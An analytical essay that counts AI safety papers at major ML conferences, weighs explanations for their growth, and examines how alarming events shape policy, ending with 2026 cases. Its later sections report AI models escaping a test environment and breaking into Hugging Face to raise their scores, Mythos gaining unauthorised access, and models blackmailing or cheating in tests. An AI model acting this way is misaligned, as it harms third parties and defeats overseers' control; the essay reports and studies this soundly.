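The most direct count of researchers' output covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general work on AI's capabilities. "Safety" here means work on how advanced systems might go wrong or escape control. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets in December.

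| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2024, the number of papers accepted at the conferences increased 1.8-fold, while the number of safety papers increased 7.7-fold. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share, there would have been about 86 of them in 2024 instead of 370.

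That comparison overstates ChatGPT's effect, because safety's share of papers was already rising. Between 2019 and 2022 it grew by about 42 per cent a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought it to 1.9 per cent in 2024, or about 173 papers. The actual number was more than twice that, so the earlier trend accounts for a little under half of the 2024 total. This is a rough estimate, since the trend starts from only nine papers in 2019.

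Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same pattern at ten venues, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers there rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. The two counts overlap heavily and rely on models from the same family, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Silva also reclassified a sample using Gemma, a model from a different company, Google. The two models' classifications matched for 98 per cent of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, and for 85 per cent on whether that concern was central to the paper or a side note. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

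Both counts include only papers from main conference programmes. Much safety research appears in workshops, company reports, preprints and blog posts, so the counts measure how far the subject has entered mainstream machine learning better than they measure its total size.

### Why a broader count stays near 2 per cent

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, reports a far less dramatic change. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over the period, with an especially big jump in 2023, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

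Much of the apparent conflict comes from the dates. ETO's figure stops in 2023, when safety's share at the three conferences was 1.5 per cent, lower than ETO's. The conference share rose sharply the following year. More recent figures from ETO, for 2019 to 2024, imply a total of about 56,000 articles, but it is unclear whether safety's share of all AI research has risen above 2 per cent.

ETO also counts different things. Its total includes AI articles from all kinds of publications, as long as they have an English title and abstract. Many of these apply AI to other subjects and have little reason to discuss safety. Its definition of safety is deliberately broad and covers almost anything people commonly associate with AI safety or security. By that definition, the field was already large in 2019. From then to 2024, American output grew by only 66 per cent, while Chinese output grew by 365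 per cent and Indian output grew almost sixteenfold.

Even counts of the same conferences can differ greatly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for keywords and then had a language model check the results. They counted work on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) as safety, even when the system did only one narrow task. Silva put most such work under reliability. Of the 1,882 papers that Silva compared from those Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27 per cent met Silva's narrower definition. A figure for "AI safety research" therefore means little without its definition, although a count that applies one definition throughout can still show a trend.

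### Why the number of papers jumped

The timing is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, given how long papers take to publish. ICLR closes submissions in the autumn before each conference, ICML in January or early February, and NeurIPS in May. Submissions for ICLR 2023 therefore closed before ChatGPT's release, and those for ICML 2023 closed less than two months after it, so only NeurIPS left much time for new work that year. The number more than tripled in 2024, the first year in which all three conferences could accept papers planned and written after the release.

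But GPT-4, the open letters and several models that anyone could download also appeared in 2023, so we can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's using publication dates alone. The dates also don't show why researchers wrote the papers. They may have come to see safety as a respectable subject, had new models to study, or had more money available. Some may also have relabelled work they were doing anyway.

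Silva's figures show that growth was very uneven across the subject. If respectability were the main cause, we would expect growth in every part, including those that had seemed most eccentric.

| Type of research | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding what happens inside models | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacking, training, testing and protecting models | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
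| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. It is close to the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and doesn't require a chatbot. Its share of papers fell almost to zero because the number of papers on it stayed about the same while other topics grew. Its specialists may prefer to publish elsewhere, but there is no sign that ChatGPT made other researchers want to join them.

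The growth came in work that needs a model to experiment on. One example is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out how it fails. A typical paper describes how to make a chatbot answer a request that its makers trained it to refuse. Other researchers then design safeguards against the attack, and others try to break those. Before 2022, there were few capable systems with such refusals, and most researchers could not use them. Afterwards, anyone with an internet connection could start this work, much as the COMPAS file let computer scientists study risk scores without going to court for the records.

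The percentages for 2020 are based on only 34 papers. The three-conference count also has a different mix of topics from 2020 to 2022, when adversarial robustness was the largest. The growth in work on chat models is far too large for either issue to matter.

But new models cannot be the whole explanation, because people who study the ethics of AI had access to the same ones. The number of ethics papers in Silva's total rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. If ChatGPT had simply made researchers more concerned about harm from AI, or given everyone more to study, the share of ethics papers should have grown as well. Safety may have gained more because its researchers already studied refusals and training from human feedback, and chatbots were products that used both. Its standing with the large laboratories and its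 new support from governments probably helped too.

The best evidence that safety research became more acceptable is the change in who writes it. In the three-conference count, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, either through an author or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link. The number without one rose from 4 to 804. By the standard set out at the beginning, this is a strong sign that the subject has become mainstream, because people outside the founding group now do most of the work. ETO found that safety articles receive 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles generally. This also suggests that the subject has become mainstream, although a few famous papers can raise an average a good deal.

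This respectability may not have come from ChatGPT. By 2019, two-thirds of researchers had said the subject should get more priority, but they published very little on it over the next three years, so approval alone was evidently not enough to produce research. It probably did affect how people responded once chatbots appeared, since a doctoral student who wanted to work on safety in 2023 was less likely to have a supervisor who thought the subject was silly.

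The same figures show that dedicated safety money can explain only a small part of the growth. Papers with a link to a safety organisation or funder increased by 145 between 2019 and 2026, about 15 per cent of the total increase of 945. The share rises to 17 per cent after allowing for the one in ten affiliations that the search may have missed. Over the whole period, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledge the next largest private funder. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42.

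Money could still have had a larger indirect effect. Grants and company salaries paid for many of the early papers, tools and tests that outsiders later used. Employees of the big laboratories also helped with papers that others led. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers in all, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The search would probably have missed ordinary government grants. The hope of a well-paid job at one of these companies may also attract students who never receive a safety grant, and counting acknowledgements cannot detect that.

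After the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy's reviewers suspected some researchers of relabelling their existing work as safety research. Silva's method offers a partial check for this. If researchers were adding a sentence about safety to unrelated papers, the number of papers with a passing mention should have grown faster than the number with safety as a main aim. Instead, the gap between the two stayed at roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points while safety's share rose, so a growing proportion of the papers that mentioned safety were mainly about it. Also, 37 per cent of the safety papers name no harm in their abstracts, which would be odd if researchers were trying to benefit from the label.

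A different kind of relabelling is harder to rule out because it follows from the definitions. Silva's rules class an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model as safety research. A researcher who studied adversarial images in 2021 and jailbreaks in 2024 would therefore count as having moved into AI safety, even if their methods and opinions stayed the same. Many machine learning researchers switched to language models in those years, so this could explain a sizeable part of the growth, particularly in robustness and red-teaming. No one seems to have followed individual authors from one subject to the other, which would be the obvious way to measure this.

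The availability of chat models therefore seems the most important of the four causes. It explains the timing, the choice of subjects, and why some people entered the field without setting out to. Earlier approval of the subject probably made the response larger. Dedicated funding directly accounts for only a small part of the response, and the size of the relabelling effect is unknown.

The research that became common is also quite far from the concerns that started the field. Most of the new research is about how to understand, train, attack and protect the language models that companies already sell. In Silva's count, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, controlling systems that may be untrustworthy, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. The share is about 4 per cent in the three-conference count, partly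 because that count runs into 2026. Laboratories and specialist groups publish much of this work outside the conferences, so it is less neglected than these percentages imply. Only about 11 per cent of the abstracts mention harm to people today, and 8 of the 2,182 papers mention race.

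## Why many alarming events change little, and how AI incidents compare

Computer security, ozone research, algorithmic fairness and AI safety each have a famous event in their history, but people remember these events for what followed them. Near misses that changed nothing are rarely written about, so the famous cases don't show that alarming events usually lead to new research or new laws.

Someone watching an alarming event unfold wants to know how often events of that kind lead to change. Answering that requires a list that includes events that were forgotten. If we instead start from major policy changes and look for a striking event shortly before each one, we will nearly always find one, since something alarming happens in most years.

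One existing list, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), describes twelve events that campaigners used to argue for controls on a technology or an industry. Some response followed in all but two cases. The list also rates how much harm each event did and how relevant it was to the danger campaigners feared.

| Event | Harm | Relevance | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Reinforced a tightening of US rules that had already begun |
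| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | High | Two treaties, and the closure of Italy's nuclear plants |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Significant regionally | Low | More opposition to genetically modified food in Europe, and in effect an EU moratorium |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | The same opposition and moratorium |
| COVID-19 as a possible laboratory leak, 2019 | Significant globally | Unclear | Some efforts to ban risky virus research, but no significant change |

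This list of cases leaves out all the harmless or irrelevant events that nobody took up. It therefore cannot really support the conclusion it suggests, that an event can be taken up without causing serious harm or being closely connected to the danger.

Hindsight can also exaggerate the effects of a famous event. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole's discovery, but countries signed the convention two months before the British paper reporting the hole came out.

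A few forgotten events are easy to find. American reactors had several accidents between the 1950s and the early 1970s, some fatal, and none got nearly as much attention as Three Mile Island. A complete list would also include Chubachi's low ozone readings and Whiteacre's study of a biased risk score.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, roughly 45 per cent were on each side.

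The size of the accident does not explain this reaction. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days earlier. After the accident, the plant's owners made reassuring statements that they had to retract, so the news seemed to follow the film's plot.

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission investigated, and the federal regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance. This put pressure on the worst operators. Several foreign governments sent observers or asked for the American reports, but no treaty followed. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and it exposed failings that the United States could correct by itself.

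The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted there was a problem. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and the other on helping affected countries.

These fairly narrow conventions covered what countries should do after an accident, not how to build or run a reactor. Countries could also agree on them so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on its staff and the Soviet Union as a member. Without it, Cold War opponents would first have had to agree on who should convene the talks.

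The two accidents are partly connected. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded a world association modelled on the American institute. Three Mile Island had produced a model that other countries could use, but they adopted it only after a much worse accident gave them a reason to.

Severity alone does not explain why countries responded differently either. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, yet the main international result was a non-binding action plan. Germany decided to close all its reactors, despite being on the other side of the world.

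### How COVID-19 took over the agenda

COVID-19 did not meet most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, but it still dominated politics. DeLeo and colleagues compared it with earlier outbreaks by counting how often new diseases came up each quarter in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. They report that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and an increase in newspaper stories of more than three times the normal level.

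These figures are probably too low, because DeLeo and colleagues seem to have read their model's coefficients directly as percentages. In this type of model, a coefficient b multiplies the expected count by eᵇ. Their coefficients of 0.706 and 3.394 would therefore mean about twice as many entries in the *Record* and about thirty times as many stories.

The same model shows that attention only loosely follows the number of people affected. About eight additional human cases of bird flu were associated with roughly a third more entries in the *Record*. Officials were worried about what the virus might become, and even a few new cases reminded them of that risk.

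The attention COVID-19 drew did not at first lead Congress to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and September 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, or relaxed existing rules, but made no changes designed to prevent a similar crisis. The study ended during the pandemic, so it covers only the early response. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but it has no means of enforcement and the United States stayed out.

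Laboratory safety is a clearer example of a missed opportunity. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development. A page on its website, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that even a small chance that such laboratory work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 there was still no global ban, and the dispute over the virus's origin may have made one harder to get.

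DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017), who has studied policy after floods, that helps explain this uneven record. Policy windows open when experience of the same problem accumulates, and tend not to open after a single event. The experience of neighbouring places can count too. This pattern fits Kingdon's remark that a second disaster can make the first look like part of a trend. It also fits the two nuclear accidents and the worms of 2001 that finally brought money for computer security research.

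If O'Donovan is right, the selection problem is worse than it first appears, because people will credit the last event in a series even though it might have changed nothing if it had come first.

### What helps a treaty may not help a research field

Some writers on AI governance have tried to work out which crises lead to international agreements. One proposal, based mainly on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, has five conditions:

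- An established body can bring governments together and has the expertise to draft an agreement.
- It is clear what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The political interests of the main countries do not pull them apart.
- A technical or legal remedy is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions reasonably well, while Three Mile Island lacked harm across borders. After COVID-19, the argument over the virus's origin and the rivalry between the United States and China made agreement harder. But five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so four cases are too few to test them, particularly when the outcomes were known in advance. The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a way to predict a treaty.

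The conditions are much worse at predicting which events will lead to new research. Harm across borders seems irrelevant, since the COMPAS data came from one county in Florida. Political agreement may matter where research is expensive, as with flights over Antarctica or the cybersecurity grants of 2002, but it mattered little to computer scientists who could download the COMPAS data.

A clear cause may even make an event less likely to prompt research, because researchers need something to find out. The ozone hole and the dispute over COMPAS both left them with a puzzle, but the Morris worm did not. Governments, by contrast, want to know whom or what to blame before they sign an agreement.

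Similarly, a ready remedy speeds up a treaty but can leave researchers with less to do. They need methods and data they can apply to a problem that is still open. An established group of people helps both treaties and research, though for research it might be a workshop and a few funders instead of a UN agency. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, but it could explain why the same event can transform a field and leave the law unchanged, or the reverse.

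### The argument over warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable. People use the term loosely, though, and AI Impacts quotes one definition that requires a global catastrophe. It distinguishes warning shots from a "fire alarm", which may do no harm but makes it common knowledge that it is time to act, and makes acting socially acceptable.

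Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until an alarming event occurs. The danger sounds like science fiction, and governments are generally bad at acting on predictions. After an accident, campaigners could ask officials to respond to a real event instead of a scenario, and people who had worried privately would learn that others were worried too. The change in American opinion after Three Mile Island suggests that attitudes can shift within days, even when an accident does little damage.

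Sceptics answer that there have already been plenty of warnings. The If Anyone Builds It site lists AI models that cheated on programming tasks, or that tried in laboratory tests to blackmail people or escape. Around 2010, some people thought that behaviour like this would get the world's attention. According to the site, the world was nearly indifferent, partly because each case happened in the least worrying way possible. The next attempt then no longer seems new, even if it is slightly more competent. This is a fair description of events up to 2025, but most of the site's examples come from tests, and an incident with a real victim might have a different effect.

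Another objection is that people learn from an event only if they already know how to interpret it. Imagine that an AI system running hospital equipment causes several thousand deaths. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and people would first blame a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have lost interest, and many would not believe the finding. On this view, campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not a disaster is coming.

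Three Mile Island is partly a counterexample, because people did not need to understand the technology to fear it. In one poll, 36 per cent of respondents thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce, and this kind of confusion made the alarm worse. But the film had still prepared people by giving them a story about a dangerous reactor and a dishonest company. Preparation probably affects what people demand after an event more than whether they become alarmed.

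A disaster might also strengthen the case for building more powerful AI. The If Anyone Builds It site argues that a superintelligent system would not make clumsy mistakes, so any warning shot would come from a much weaker one. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, companies could say that the danger was bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

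The site also includes a reply to this. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Mad cow disease similarly helped opponents of genetically modified food, although genetic modification did not cause the disease.

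Both sides therefore give similar practical advice, which is to have allies and proposals ready. They disagree about whether to expect events to help and how much to do before one happens. Some campaigners also find it repugnant to hope for a disaster they are trying to prevent.

### Mythos and the June order

The events of 2026 partly test these predictions. In April, Anthropic announced that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release to the general public, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, the lawyer Forrest (2026) describes the announcement as a wake-up call for many people in government and business.

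On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. There is good evidence from the time that Mythos was one reason for it. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that models like Mythos had "spooked the government". A briefing from the law firm Foley, *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means for Your Business* (2026), also describes the order as a response to concerns about Mythos and a similar OpenAI model.

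The order did less than the administration had considered. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration was briefly interested in licensing the most powerful models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled an earlier version, and that the final one does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Companies may submit a model for review up to 30 days before its release. The order's opening section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

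As PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out, the review closely resembles the compulsory one that Trump revoked on his first day in office. Mythos seems to have led officials to bring back an existing idea in a voluntary form. Kingdon would expect this, within the limits of American politics.

However, Anthropic chose when to announce the Mythos model and how to describe it, so this was not an accident. Like ChatGPT's release, the announcement demonstrated an ability, and people had to imagine the harm.

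### The Hugging Face breach

An event in July came much closer to Birkland's definition. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get material that would improve their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

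The Hugging Face breach was sudden and unusual, and it had an identifiable victim. The immediate damage was limited, but the breach showed that worse could happen, for example in a hospital or a power grid. Many people called it a warning shot, including OpenAI in August, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

People immediately disagreed about what the breach meant. Some observers told Booth that it was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it had cheated to do what it was asked. Others saw an ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited high-risk systems, pointed out that the test environment had never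 been fully sealed off.

Woodward meant to correct the more dramatic headlines by describing a system that cheats to achieve the goal it was given. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described the same behavior ten years earlier, as reward hacking. To people who knew that paper, Woodward's description would have sounded like confirmation of their fears.

OpenAI also changed its interpretation. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had turned to "misaligned strategies", which go against what people intend, to solve hard tasks. Its August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking by name. This supports the view that an event needs people who are prepared to interpret it. Earlier research gave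 investigators a concept for what they had found, but even specialists took several weeks to settle on it.

The breach also exposed a gap in the law. California and New York had recently passed laws that require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So OpenAI did not have to disclose what its models had done. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure.

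This resembles the Morris worm quite closely. In 1988 people did not know whom to tell about an attack, and DARPA created CERT in response. The problem in 2026 was that no one had a duty to tell anybody, and a small advisory team could not fix that because it required legislation.

### What Congress did with it

The fastest response in Congress came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. It was probably the bill that Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had introduced the resolution written by ChatGPT, was still promoting with a Republican colleague in September. The idea was not new, since a California bill that the governor vetoed had included a kill switch two years earlier.

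Senators from both parties also responded by demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, sent the company 16 questions and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation.

By September, though, the breach was only one of several reasons for alarm. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill. Coxon had warned that a race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. This insider's warning, much like Hinton's in 2023, may have done more for the bill than the breach did. The senators were also building on legislation that a committee had approved in the previous Congress,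 according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The proposals were now more ambitious than June's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

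OpenAI also wanted Congress to act. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called for compulsory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The company now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, citing the recent jump in capabilities. It also wanted a duty to notify other organisations when a model breaks into their systems, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face case.

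California's governor signed two of those bills at about the same time. One sets up a process for designating independent bodies to assess AI risks, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Only the timing connects these laws to the breach, since they came from a legislative session that began long before it. Six days before OpenAI's disclosure, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) already described safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois as a trend.

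On 16 September, only a week after OpenAI declared that the window for federal legislation was open, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of a law before the November elections as essentially gone. Trump had called the issue a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Roll Call found no bill with enough support to pass.

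In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and Congress had more proposals than it could use, but the politics were unfavourable. The harm had made the danger believable to some members of both parties, but it had not persuaded those who controlled what came to a vote, and it was small enough for them to dismiss.

The prediction that people would treat an incident as a case for more AI was partly right. Johnson's argument about China was one example. Lehane argued that advanced AI can help defenders for a limited period before attackers get equally powerful tools. OpenAI also said it hoped to build automated researchers that would make later models safer. But it accepted in the same statement that development might have to slow or stop, so it was not simply using the breach to argue for going faster.

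Three Mile Island may be the closest precedent. That accident also caused great alarm and little measurable harm, and the institute the industry created in response was among its most useful results. In September, OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories set voluntary standards together, starting with monitoring. The nuclear institute worked because it inspected its members and compared them with one another. Voluntary AI standards without inspections would lack what made the institute effective.

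### Whether incidents add up or wear off

The July breach was far from the first incident of its kind. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it seemed like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model got out of its closed environment. Anthropic had disclosed in April that Mythos gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company discovered when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. OpenAI now keeps a public page on cases in which its models have affected other organisations, and calls the Hugging Face breach the most severe it has found. Outsiders could not react to the internal incidents until the companies disclosed them, so the selection problem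 begins with which incidents a company chooses or is obliged to report.

Mythos also caused concern in Brussels. On 1 June, according to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the model. An agreement with one company is much easier to reach than a treaty. An incident that damaged public services in another country would meet the condition of cross-border harm, but governments would still need an established body to draft an agreement and enough common interest to sign it.

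Public unease about AI predated the July breach, although the breach may have added to it. Soon after the June order, CSIS was already describing the administration's hands-off approach as out of step with most of the country. Grants take so long to award that a change in research funding priorities would hardly be visible by December.

O'Donovan's finding and the If Anyone Builds It argument lead to opposite predictions about repeated incidents. If experience accumulates, each incident should make the next harder to dismiss, and governments should respond more strongly over time. If people get used to such incidents, later ones will get less attention than the first. The move from a voluntary review in June to proposals for blocking models in September looks more like accumulation. But those months also brought more capable models and warnings from inside the companies, and Congress had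 still not passed anything when it turned to the elections.
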